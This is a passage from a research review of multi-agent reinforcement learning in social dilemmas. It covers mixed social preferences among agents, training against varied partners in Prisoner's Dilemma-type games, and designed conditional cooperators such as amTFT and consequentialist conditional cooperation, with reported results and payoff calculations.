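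In a separate experiment, they varied the number of agents trained together from one to eight, which made behaviour more diverse. They then placed one agent from each population with five from another in HarvestPatch. Agents from larger populations earned no more than agents trained in self-play (p = 1.0). Larger populations did help in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and in Capture the Flag, a competitive team game. The experiment didn't vary SVO, so it doesn't test mixed preferences, but it shows that training with more varied co-players doesn't automatically prepare an agent for strangers in a social dilemma.

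An agent can even learn to defect by training with a mix of unconditional co-players. Madhushani and colleagues found this when they trained a selfish agent against partners with different social value orientations (SVOs) in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Mixing different moral rules

Agents can differ in the kind of preference they have as well as its strength. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studied nine types of agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. One type was selfish, four were prosocial, and four had preferences opposite to the prosocial ones. Each population had 16 agents, with eight of one type and one of each of the other eight types.

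In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent chose a partner after seeing each candidate's last move, and the pair then played one round. The moral agents learned only from their moral reward, so losing game points didn't in itself discourage them. The table shows the results, averaged over 20 runs, when each prosocial type was in the majority.

| Majority type | Moral reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
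| Utilitarian | The pair's total payoff | About 70% cooperation |
| Kindness | A bonus for every cooperative move | About 70% cooperation |
| Deontological | A penalty of 5 for defecting on a partner whose last move was cooperative | About 60% cooperation, with frequent exploitation |
| Equality | A higher reward for more equal payoffs | Less cooperation, but also less exploitation |

The deontological agents earned the fewest game points of any type. Tennant and colleagues describe these agents' rule as conditional cooperation, but it only penalises defecting on a cooperator. It treats cooperating with a defector and defecting back the same, whereas a conditional cooperator would defect back. The agents learned to cooperate almost always and to choose partners that had just defected, since nothing they did with those partners could be penalised. Agents that preferred to defect then exploited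 them.

The equality agents had a reason to respond in kind, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equal outcomes. They cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time, but when they were in the majority, the selfish agent cooperated at nearly the same rate. Utilitarian majorities cooperated more but gave the selfish agent less reason to do so, and it cooperated only about 10 per cent of the time.

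All nine populations were mixed, so the experiment compares populations with different majorities and doesn't show whether mixing itself helps. The deontological agents' losses depended partly on partner selection.

The danger that a mix of preferences poses to its generous members may also depend on what agents can observe about one another. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) ran a survival simulation with language-model agents, starting each run with two agents of each of four moral types. When agents could see each other's types, kin-focused agents lived off the help of universal helpers and used the surplus to raise their own families. The kin-focused type survived in six of eight runs and the universal helpers in four. When types were hidden, universal helpers survived in all four runs and kin-focused agents in two. These are too few runs for a precise comparison.

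### Holding the average fixed

Two 2026 papers separate spread from the average more cleanly, although the agents in both are selfish and differ in other ways.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, varied how fast agents learn. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. An agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and with probability q after its partner defects. At each step, each of the 2,500 agents adjusts its p and q in the direction that most improves its own payoff against the population.

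When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in constant defection. When rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, with the same average, the population approached *generous tit-for-tat*, which nearly always returns cooperation and forgives defection about half the time when b = 1 and c = 0.5.

The difference arises because an agent loses c with each extra cooperative move and gains b(p − q), where p and q are its partner's. Cooperating more is therefore a net gain only if the partner's p − q is above c/b. At first the population doesn't reciprocate enough, so agents learn to defect. Fast learners do so first, and some slow learners still have a high p when everyone has stopped forgiving. These remaining reciprocators make cooperation worthwhile again. The variety matters early on, since introducing different learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed did not rescue a uniform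 population.

Wolfe and Plotkin also tested recovery by changing the strategies of random parts of a population that had reached generous tit-for-tat. In 500 simulations of each kind, populations with varied learning rates always returned to reciprocating cooperation and uniform ones never did. However, the disturbed agents could still learn, unlike a permanent defector. A permanent defector earns 0.5 points a round against generous tit-for-tat, the same as it would by cooperating, so it has no incentive to exploit the policy. But the agent playing generous tit-for-tat drops from 0.5 to −0.25 because it keeps forgiving, so a badly trained or hostile partner could still do it considerable harm.

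Varied learning rates may matter less in ordinary reinforcement learning, where updates are already noisy. In the same model, adding a little noise to the updates of a uniform population also led to a strategy close to generous tit-for-tat.

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, studied differences in how often agents cooperate. In their game, a partner's cooperation is worth b to an agent, and defecting always earns the agent an extra c. Two players stay together only if both cooperate, and otherwise draw new partners. For episodes of two rounds, Russell and colleagues show that agents learn to cooperate more, on average, only if

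b × variance − 2c > 0

where the variance is that of the agents' cooperation rates. If all agents cooperate half the time, the variance is zero and cooperation declines. If half cooperate 90 per cent of the time and the rest 10 per cent, the average is the same but the variance is 0.16, so cooperation increases if b is more than 12.5 times c. Variation matters because keeping a partner is valuable only if a replacement might be worse. Without the rule that keeps cooperating pairs together, the same variation has no benefit, and the population moves towards defection.

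### Choosing the mix

The simplest method is a sweep, which means training many populations with different settings and keeping the best. McKee and colleagues trained 80 mixed populations per game to cover 20 combinations of mean and spread at a single value of w. Which population is best also depends on the measure. In HarvestPatch, collective return favours uniform altruists, while equality favours a uniform 45° population. Mohamed and colleagues chose their settings using both collective return and Nash welfare, which is based on the product of the agents' returns and so heavily penalises leaving one agent with nothing. But even a fairness measure can favour an exploitable mix if it is calculated only from games within the population, so a sweep that aims for robustness has to include defectors in the test.

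McKee and colleagues suggest using evolution to find good SVO distributions. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) adds that evolutionary pressure may favour mixed populations because they perform well. However, selection on individual returns could still remove the most generous agents, since they tended to earn less relative to their co-players. Such selection favoured selfish reward networks in Wang and colleagues' experiment with random matching. To preserve a useful mix, evolution would probably have to select whole populations, with the mean and spread of SVO as inherited traits.

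Agents can also learn how much reward to share, so that the mix of preferences is itself learned. Gemp and colleagues describe a method in which agents adjust their sharing to reduce an estimate of how much the group loses through self-interest. In several social dilemmas, this improved the outcome for every agent as well as for the group. Another option is to redraw preferences at the start of each episode. Agents then train across many mixes, and the designer chooses a range of preferences instead of one fixed population.

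Whichever method a designer uses, a Schelling diagram would show who benefits from the mix. Guo and colleagues found greed but no fear in the *OpenSocialJax* version of Cleanup, so a mix with a high total reward there could still give its cooperators a reason to defect.

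## Can training against varied partners teach an agent when to cooperate?

A selfish agent can learn to cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors by training against varied partners, but only if enough of those partners respond to how it treats them. If the partners differ only in how generous they are, the agent can learn to defect on everyone.

### How many partners have to answer defection?

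Suppose an agent trains for the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma against a pool of partners, without being told which kind it has met. A share q of the pool always cooperates and the rest always defect. Tit-for-tat earns 30q + 9(1 − q) on average, and constant defection earns 50q + 10(1 − q). Constant defection therefore earns 1 + 19q more, which is positive for any q. No other policy can do better, because these partners make the same moves whatever the agent does, and defecting earns more in every round.

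If tit-for-tat players replace the unconditional cooperators and their share is p, tit-for-tat earns 9 + 21p and constant defection earns 10 + 4p. Tit-for-tat therefore earns more once p exceeds 1/17 (about 6 per cent).

If the pool also has a share u of unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat outscores constant defection only when 17p > 1 + 19u. With equal numbers of the three strategies, constant defection earns 24.7 points and tit-for-tat earns 23. Adding unconditional cooperators to a training pool can therefore make an agent less cooperative.

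A learning agent can also find policies other than these two. If the pool contains only tit-for-tat players and defectors, and fewer than half play tit-for-tat, the best policy defects in the first round to test the partner. If the partner defected, the agent keeps defecting. If the partner cooperated, the agent cooperates from round two through round nine, accepting one round of retaliation, and defects in the last. This earns 31 points against tit-for-tat and 10 against a defector. But two agents with this policy would both defect in the first round and keep defecting until the end. An agent can therefore respond optimally to its training pool, lose nothing to a defector and still fail to cooperate with copies of itself. Adding partners that never forgive a defection would make defecting in the first round much less attractive.

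### Pools that contain known strategies

Decades of computer tournaments for the Prisoner's Dilemma have produced many strategies that researchers can reuse as training partners. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against a library of over 170 opponents, using the same payoffs as the running example. They used evolutionary and particle swarm algorithms, which search by repeatedly varying promising candidates.

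In a tournament of 176 strategies with 200-round matches, trained strategies took the top 11 places by score. The top three never defected first and quickly retaliated against weaker strategies that defected. The strategy that always defected outscored its opponent in about 162 of its 175 matches, but it was not among the 15 highest scorers. The training goal also affected how strategies behaved. When Harper and colleagues selected strategies for their ability to take over a population, two of the resulting strategies used secret handshakes.

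Those strategies mostly faced opponents from the library they had trained on. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, also tested agents with new partners, in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma where R = 4 and the other payoffs match the running example. Their pool had nine strategies, including constant cooperation, constant defection, tit-for-tat and "cooperate until defected on". The new partners were 512 randomly altered versions of these. An agent playing with a copy of itself trained on the pair's average reward.

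| Partners in training | Average with training partners | Worst training partner | Average with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 7.25 | 0.47 | 6.49 |
| All partners equally often | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 |
| Mix chosen to minimise the agent's return | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 |
| Mix chosen to maximise the agent's regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 7.96 |
| No training (random moves) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 7.47 |

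The agent trained in self-play did worse with its worst partner than an agent moving at random. It scored 0.47 points, close to the zero that an unconditional cooperator earns from a defector. When every partner appeared equally often in training, the agent learned a policy close to "cooperate until defected on". Against a constant defector, that policy earns nothing in the first round and one point in each of the other two, which matches the 2.00 in the table.

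In the third condition, an adversary kept changing the mix of partners to lower the agent's return. The adversary settled on the constant defector, so the agent had no practice with cooperators and learned mostly to defect. This guaranteed it three points, but its largest *regret* was 9. Regret is the gap between what an agent earns in a situation and the most it could have earned there. Over three rounds, two cooperating copies earn 12 points each and two defecting copies earn 3 each, which would account for the whole regret of 9. The zero-sum measure of exploitability has the same flaw, since it also favours permanent defection.

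Choosing the mix by regret avoided most of this, with a largest regret of 3.79, compared with 4.97 for the equal mix. The mostly defecting agent still had the highest average with new partners, possibly because the altered strategies punished defection less reliably. Three rounds also leave little time for punishment.

In a cooking game that rewarded both players for every soup, agents did best when trained with the mix of partners that minimised their return. They averaged 195.7 points with new partners, compared with 151.4 for agents trained with an equal mix and 117.4 for agents trained by self-play. Neither player could gain by exploiting the other, so training for the worst case taught agents to work with difficult partners.

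### Partners that vary only in generosity

Most games have no library of known strategies, so researchers have to generate the partners. Madhushani and colleagues used Social Value Orientation to do this in two-player versions of Melting Pot's token-collecting games.

For each of three such games, Madhushani and colleagues trained four bots with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. The bot at −15° was slightly competitive, since it valued its partner's losses. Each bot played half its episodes with copies of itself and half with the other bots. They then froze the bots and trained a selfish newcomer against them.

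| Game | Newcomer's payoff against a cooperator: cooperate / defect | Against a defector: cooperate / defect | What the newcomer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 4 / 2 | 0 / 2 | Mostly to do what its partner does |
| Chicken | 3 / 5 | 2 / 0 | Mostly to do the opposite |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 / 5 | 0 / 1 | Always to defect |

In each game, the newcomer learned the best response to each kind of bot. This produced conditional play in Stag Hunt and Chicken, but in Chicken it learned to exploit cooperators and yield to defectors. So learning to tell partners apart doesn't by itself make an agent a conditional cooperator.

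The Prisoner's Dilemma here had the same payoffs as the running example. With those payoffs, a linear SVO makes an agent's choice depend on its partner's only at angles between 14.0° and 33.7°, and none of the four angles falls in that range. As expected, the bots learned unconditional policies, so the pool was like the mix of unconditional cooperators and defectors above, and constant defection was the best response to it.

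Madhushani and colleagues then tested the newcomers with unfamiliar partners. In six of the ten scenarios for each two-player game, the partner's behaviour depended on what the newcomer did. They also used Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game in which some mushrooms reward the eater and others reward everyone else. They scaled the scores in each scenario so that the best agent got 1 and the worst got 0.

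| Training partners | Stag Hunt | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots with varied SVOs | 0.876 | 0.696 | 0.738 | 0.619 |
| The same, plus earlier versions | 0.830 | 0.668 | 0.702 | 0.764 |
| Selfish bots | 0.856 | 0.745 | 0.777 | 0.612 |
| The same, plus earlier versions | 0.847 | 0.723 | 0.783 | 0.846 |
| None (the selfish bots themselves) | 0.850 | 0.723 | 0.754 | 0.660 |
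| The test partners | 0.988 | 0.958 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

The rows with earlier versions use *fictitious co-play*, which adds copies of each bot saved earlier in its training, so that the newcomer also plays with less skilled partners.

Among agents that hadn't trained on the test, those trained with bots of varied social value orientations (SVOs) scored best only in Stag Hunt, where they beat those trained with selfish bots by just 0.02. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, they scored lower than those trained with selfish bots. In Mushrooms, adding earlier versions of the bots helped far more than varying the bots' preferences. These averages come from three training runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. All the newcomers in the Prisoner's Dilemma always defected, and Madhushani and colleagues could not explain why those trained with selfish bots scored higher. As in other Melting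 Pot tests, an agent can also raise its score by exploiting a cooperator.

### Randomising who cares about whom

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, found a way for agents to create responsive partners for one another. Every training episode goes through these steps:

1. The environment divides the agents at random into groups, some of which may have only one member.
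2. Each agent receives a random weight for the reward of every member of its group, including itself. The environment scales each agent's weights so that they add up to 1. Together they form a *reward-sharing matrix*.
3. Each agent sees a noisy copy of the matrix. The amount of noise varies by agent and by relationship, and the agent knows how noisy each number is.
4. The agents play and learn from their weighted rewards. The next episode starts with new groups, weights and noise.

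For example, an agent that draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for its partner ends up with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In Baker's Prisoner's Dilemma, T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 points and raises its partner's by 4, whatever the partner does. In a single round, the agent therefore prefers to cooperate if its partner's weight is more than half its own. Two agents share a group in half of all episodes, and the random weights meet this condition in three-quarters of those. So an agent would prefer to cooperate in about three out of eight episodes, and its partner doesn't know for certain which ones.

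Baker proposes that an agent unsure whether its partner is a friend or a foe has to react to how the partner behaves. Groups are mutual, so if a partner's cooperation suggests that it cares about the agent, it also suggests that the agent has a stake in the partner's reward and therefore a reason to cooperate in return. Once many agents reciprocate, even one that cares only about itself can gain by cooperating, as it would in a pool with enough tit-for-tat players.

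Economists had already studied a similar effect. As Baker recounts, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that rational players often cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a fixed number of times if they think the other player might be using tit-for-tat or might like cooperating.

After training, Baker tests the agents in the original selfish game by giving each agent's own reward a weight of 1 and removing the noise. These settings lie within the range the agents trained on. Unlike most uses of intrinsic reward, this method no longer includes other agents' rewards in an agent's own reward during the test.

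### What the agents learned

In the two-player game, each training episode had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round. Test episodes lasted exactly ten rounds, but the agents could not see when the game would end. The table compares Baker's method with variants of it.

| Training | Behaviour in the selfish game |
|---|---|
| Own reward only | Constant defection |
| Random weights, with separate noise for each agent | Cooperation with copies, and more defection against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator |
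| Random weights, with the same noise for both agents | Constant defection |
| Random weights, with equal noise levels but separate errors | Cooperation with copies, but often with a constant defector too |
| Nearly equal sharing within teams, and no noise | No reciprocity |

Agents that know exactly who their teammates are can cooperate with teammates and defect on everyone else without watching what anyone does. That would explain why fixed sharing without noise never led to reciprocity. Higher noise limits made reciprocity appear sooner. Baker also had agents play against earlier versions of the policy 10 per cent of the time, which made reciprocity much more stable.

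In the comparison with equal-sharing teams, Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if it defected at least one more time against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. This is a weak test in a ten-round game, since a policy could pass and still lose most of its points to the defector. Baker also used only fixed opponents, so a partner trained against the finished agents might have found ways to exploit them.

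Baker next tested whether agents could learn from games they only watched. In a three-player version, two randomly chosen agents played each round while all three observed. In one test, a constant cooperator or constant defector replaced one player, and the agent under test sat out until the final round, when it played the replacement for the first time. Agents trained with noise defected more often against the defector than against the cooperator. Agents trained selfishly or without noise never learned to do this.

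In a harder test, two trained agents built up a record of cooperation, and then one of them played a constant defector. The other agent then played both its old partner and the defector. Ideally it would cooperate with the partner and defect against the defector, but the partner may have just defected against the defector too, so the agent has to work out whether that defection was justified. Agents favoured the old partner by up to 60 per cent in some runs but were far from perfect. They learned this only with noise and many more games against earlier versions of the policy.

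### Teams and larger environments

In *Prisoner's Buddy*, each of five agents picks another agent or sits out. Two agents that pick each other earn 2 points each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, while the agent it picked gains 1. Selfish agents formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with Baker's method formed pairs that often lasted nearly the whole episode. Dividing the agents into groups during training made the pairs more stable than having every agent put some weight on every other agent's reward.

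*Oasis* is a simulated physical world with three agents and enough food for two. Agents lose health over time, can attack one another and receive a large penalty if they die. Baker's agents survived longer on average than selfish ones, but in some conditions a single agent suffered up to 90 per cent of the deaths, because the other two had learned to cooperate reliably with each other and keep it away from the food. Agents that Baker assigned to a permanent team of two earned more reward, so the learned alliances were still imperfect.

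In Cleanup and Harvest, Baker's agents earned collective returns comparable to those of earlier methods. The noise made no important difference in these games, and random but known weights were enough to achieve those returns. This weakens the case that the agents learned reciprocity here, since uncertainty about partners was central to reciprocity in the matrix game. Baker reported only collective reward and added no defectors, so the agents may have cooperated either conditionally or unconditionally.

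### Why the two studies differ

Baker and Madhushani et al. both varied how much agents cared about others, but only Baker's agents learned to reciprocate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Easier payoffs don't explain the difference, because Baker's payoffs were less favorable to reciprocity. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat beats constant defection in Baker's game only if more than 1/9 of the pool plays tit-for-tat, compared with 1/17 in the game Madhushani et al. used.

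A better explanation is that Madhushani and colleagues gave each bot one fixed preference, which it could satisfy in the Prisoner's Dilemma without paying attention to its partner. They then froze the bots, so the newcomer could not make them more responsive. Baker changed the preferences in every episode, obscured them with noise and kept all the agents learning. Each agent therefore had a reason to pay attention to its partner's behaviour, and its reactions changed what its partners learned.

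The studies also differ in their algorithms and games. Cooperating is a single move in Baker's matrix game, while Madhushani's agents had to find and collect the right tokens before they could cooperate. Training a selfish newcomer against Baker's frozen agents, or adding a few tit-for-tat bots to Madhushani's pool, would show how much partners' responsiveness matters on its own.

### Responsive partners are not always enough

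A learning algorithm may fail to discover conditional cooperation even when the pool rewards it. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten learners a reputation rule under which cooperation is stable once established. The learners still mostly defected, and cooperation reached only about 40 per cent when its benefit was ten times its cost. Adding fixed agents that already followed a suitable rule steered the learners towards cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin recount that tit-for-tat played a similar role in earlier evolutionary simulations. Most populations ended in defection, but tit-for-tat occasionally survived long enough for a more forgiving strategy to spread.

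Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed one learner among fixed partners that treated others according to their reputations. Whenever the task required telling partners apart, four standard methods learned to treat every partner the same way. The task is hard to learn because an action changes the learner's reputation first and its reward much later, through partners it has yet to meet. Lin and colleagues had their learner build models of its partners and trace each action's effect through those models. It reached 99 per cent of the reward available under full cooperation, but the method still depends on partners that respond to the learner's reputation.

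### Newer work on unfamiliar partners

Most recent research on training with varied partners uses games where all players share the same goal. *ROTATE* (2025) keeps generating teammates that an agent struggles with but can still learn to help, because training with a fixed set of partners leaves the agent unable to work with some others. *PopGen* (2026) generates partners with different habits. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with these partners took whichever job their partner left undone, while agents trained by self-play or fictitious co-play earned no reward with their worst partners. No player in such games gains by exploiting another, so the results provide little evidence about how to deal with defectors.

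Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas point out in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) that this research usually assumes that cooperating is always best. In their foraging game, two agents may want different fruits, and some fruits take two agents to collect. Their agent learns from a noisy signal of its partner's goals whether to seek help or work alone. An agent that misjudges its partner wastes time on a fruit it can't collect alone, but the partner has no reason to pretend to share the agent's goals.

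The Prisoner's Dilemma does give partners such a reason. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that learners cooperated in this game after spending half their training episodes with randomly generated partners, many of which reacted to the previous round. Learners defected when they trained only with one another.

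## Can an agent be built to stop cooperating when it is cheated?

Training against varied partners does not reliably produce a conditional cooperator, so some researchers build one directly. They train one policy to cooperate and another to defect, then write a rule for switching between them. The rule has to detect cheating in games where a defection may consist of hundreds of small actions. It also has to tolerate some errors, which can let a partner cheat without being punished.

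### Keeping a running debit

Lerer and Peysakhovich's *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT) begins with two separate runs of self-play. In one, both copies train on the sum of their rewards and learn a cooperative policy. In the other, each trains on its own reward and learns a selfish policy. The finished agent then plays as follows:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. It compares each of its partner's actions with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they differ, it estimates how much the partner gained by deviating, using a learned value function or simulations of the rest of the game.
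3. It adds this gain to a running debit.
4. Once the debit passes a threshold, it finds the smallest k for which k steps of mutual defection would cost the partner more than α times the debit. The safety margin α is at least 1.
5. It plays the selfish policy for k steps, clears the debit and returns to cooperating.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a partner gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator and loses 2 in each round of mutual defection, relative to mutual cooperation. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so for α between 1 and 2 the agent punishes for two rounds. A partner that defects once therefore earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three rounds, compared with 9 for cooperating.

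Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a partner does best to cooperate whenever an amTFT agent is cooperating, and to defect only while the agent is punishing it. The proof assumes that the agent knows the cooperative and selfish policies and their values exactly. It also assumes that the selfish policies form an equilibrium that is worse for both players than cooperation, and that the partner has no better reply to punishment than its own selfish policy. If there are several cooperative policies, any cooperative policy of one player must work with any cooperative policy of the other.

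The partner must also care enough about later rewards. With two rounds of punishment, cheating is unprofitable in this example if 2γ + 2γ² is more than 2, which requires a discount factor above about 0.62. For the same payoffs, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives thresholds of 2/3 for tit-for-tat, which punishes a single defection for one round, and 1/2 for *grim trigger*, which never stops punishing. At a discount factor of 0.6, a partner earns more against tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation (7.81) than by always cooperating (7.5).

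Because amTFT returns to cooperation after each punishment, a persistent defector can cheat it again every third round. In each three-round cycle, the defector earns 7 points and the agent 2. Over ten rounds, the defector earns 26 and the agent 6, whereas against tit-for-tat they would earn 14 and 9. The defector would have earned 30 by cooperating, but that doesn't help the agent if the defector never learns. A larger α reduces the agent's losses by lengthening the punishments, but it also makes false alarms more harmful, since the pair earns 4 points less in each round of mutual defection than in a round of mutual cooperation.

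The threshold also lets a partner exploit the agent. The agent needs a threshold because its estimates are noisy, but with a threshold of 3 it ignores a single defection. The Melting Pot bots that retaliate only after a second defection have the same weakness.

### Judging a partner by results

An amTFT agent has to see its partner's actions and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose a rule that requires neither. A consequentialist conditional cooperator (CCC) has the same two kinds of policy but decides between them by looking at its own rewards. It cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above

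(1 − α) × ρ_CC + α × ρ_CD

where ρ_CC is its average reward when both players cooperate and ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and its partner defects. Here α is a slack between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the agent more lenient.

With the running payoffs and a slack of 0.1, the threshold is 2.7 points a round. Against a permanent defector, the agent plays just like tit-for-tat. A partner that defects only in the first round can restore cooperation by cooperating for the next two rounds while the agent defects, which raises the agent's average payoff to 3.3. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

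The agent has two proven long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players eventually earn the rewards of full cooperation. If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner earns no more than it would from mutual defection. Besides assumptions like those for amTFT, the proof requires that long-run rewards not depend on where the game starts. Harvest doesn't meet this condition because a patch stripped of apples never recovers. The guarantees also don't protect the agent from a partner willing to hurt itself to harm the agent.

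Even a selfish partner can profit from the slack. In the example, a partner that defects in slightly less than one round in ten earns almost 3.2 points a round, more than the 3 it would get by always cooperating, while keeping the agent's average just above 2.7. The agent also becomes more lenient as a good record builds up. After 90 rounds of mutual cooperation, the partner can defect ten times in a row before the agent responds. Reducing the slack limits this exploitation but makes the agent more likely to mistake bad luck for cheating.

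Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in a game called Fishery, where two agents on opposite sides of a lake cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point. If an agent leaves them alone, they swim across and mature, and the partner can catch them for 3 points each. To allow for chance, they simulated many games and set the threshold near the tenth percentile of the rewards that cooperation produced, with a slack of 0.05. CCC agents cooperated with cooperators and with copies of themselves, and quickly limited what defectors could take.

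### Pong with and without luck

The same researchers compared CCC with amTFT in a version of the video game Pong. A player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so cooperators just hit the ball back and forth. In Risky Pong, the other player has a one in ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss is still 2, but a defection may not affect the other player's score for some time.

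The table gives average scores, with ordinary Pong first and Risky Pong second. The last column is a partner's score when it defects minus its score when it cooperates, so a negative number means the partner scores higher by cooperating.

| Strategy | With a copy | Against a defector | Partner's gain from defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 → −0.7 | −24.3 → −29.4 | 12.3 → 12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.9 → −5.8 | −5.9 → −5.8 | 18.4 → 22.6 |
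| amTFT | −1.6 → −3.6 | −11.1 → −8.9 | −2.6 → −2.5 |
| CCC | 0 → −0.2 | −10.5 → −18.0 | −3.3 → 5.7 |

In ordinary Pong, both methods lost less than half as much to a defector as an unconditional cooperator did, and both gave the partner a reason to cooperate. CCC did this with much less computation. But in Risky Pong, CCC lost far more, and defecting against it became profitable. A defector has about a 35 per cent chance of scoring ten points before the other player loses anything, and until then a CCC agent has no sign that it is being cheated.

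An amTFT agent responds to the expected effect of an action, so it deterred defectors even when luck affected the outcomes. In both games, however, it did worse with copies of itself than CCC did with copies of itself, probably because the amTFT copies sometimes punished each other by mistake.

The two methods performed similarly in Coins, where each agent is tempted to take coins of the other's colour. Both avoided exploitation by defectors while cooperating with cooperators. In all these comparisons, the defectors were fixed policies, so they could not learn how much cheating the debit threshold or the slack would allow.

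### Learning to match a partner

Both methods compare a partner's behaviour, or its results, with a single standard of cooperation. This comparison is difficult in Cleanup, where the group earns most if some agents clean while others eat. An agent trained to maximise the group's total might learn only one of these roles, and could then mistake an agent in the other role for a defector.

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead trained agents to match how well another agent treats its co-players. They used one selfish learner, the *innovator*, and one or more *imitators*. Imitators earn the game reward, but they also receive a penalty:

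−(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

An agent's niceness is a running total of how its actions affect others, with older actions counting for less. In one version, the researchers define it by hand, for example as the amount of waste removed in Cleanup. In the other, each imitator learns a network that estimates how much the innovator's actions raise or lower the imitator's future reward. The imitator then applies the network to its own actions, which requires both agents to have the same actions, observations and payoffs.

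If the innovator stops cleaning, the imitators have a reason to stop too. An innovator trained alongside them can learn that free riding soon leaves it with fewer apples. In both Cleanup and Harvest, groups with one innovator and four imitators earned much more than groups of five selfish learners. In a typical Cleanup episode, the innovator went to clean from time to time and several imitators followed.

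The innovator's cooperation depended on this response. Eccles and colleagues put copies of a trained innovator together without imitators and let them keep learning. Cleaning and total reward quickly fell.

Imitators responded less strongly to the innovator when niceness was learned than when it was defined by hand. Eccles and colleagues trained a network to predict the agents' actions in Cleanup and used it to measure how strongly each agent influenced the others. With hand-defined niceness, the innovator's influence on imitators was 0.97, compared with about 0.3 between other pairs. With learned niceness, it was 0.35, compared with about 0.2 between other pairs.

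In Coins, neither version cooperated as well as amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT switches between two very different policies, so a learning partner can easily connect its own defection with the punishment. Gradual imitation suits more complicated games but gives the partner a less obvious signal.

The experiments did not measure how much a defector could take from frozen imitators. The penalty gives an imitator a reason to stop cleaning if the innovator never cleans, which would limit the imitator's losses. But if all four imitators stopped, no apples would grow. Protecting each agent this way could make the group's cooperation collapse.

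### When partners disagree about what is fair

Agents can also punish each other when neither intends to cheat. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) show this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, using games that have several reasonable ways to cooperate. In their simplest example, two players each choose B or S. They earn 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. B gives the higher total, while S gives the more equal split. An agent trained to maximise the total and one trained for equality could therefore fail to agree, although each follows a defensible standard.

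The researchers modified amTFT so that its cooperative policy could maximise either the total reward or the total minus a penalty for inequality. Independently trained agents cooperated well in the Prisoner's Dilemma and ordinary Coins. In games with several reasonable outcomes, they did fairly well when their cooperative policies had the same objective, but often failed to cooperate when the objectives differed.

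One of these games was a bargaining version of Coins. The agents maximise their total reward by always collecting a shared coin together, but one of them benefits more from it. Under the inequality-averse standard, the other agent may sometimes take a separate coin to make up the difference. An amTFT agent whose standard is total reward alone can wrongly treat this as defection and punish it.

Stastny and colleagues propose an agent that accepts a set of standards. If its partner seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it still regards as defection. The table shows pairs' scores in the bargaining version of Coins, where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 is the best possible result under one of the standards.

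| First agent accepts | Second accepts total only | Second accepts inequality-averse only | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the worst pairing, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.91 when the first agent accepted both standards, and to 0.69 when only the second did. Swapping the two agents' standards gave 0.92, probably because each agent's standard then favoured the other agent, so neither had anything to punish.

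This flexibility has a price, because an agent that accepts both standards ends up following whichever one its partner insists on. The B-or-S game shows the choice this creates for designers. Suppose that two flexible agents settle on B half the time and S half the time, and ignore the rounds they need to reach agreement. The payoffs per round are then:

| First agent | Second insists on S | Second is flexible |
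|---|---|---|
| Insists on B | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

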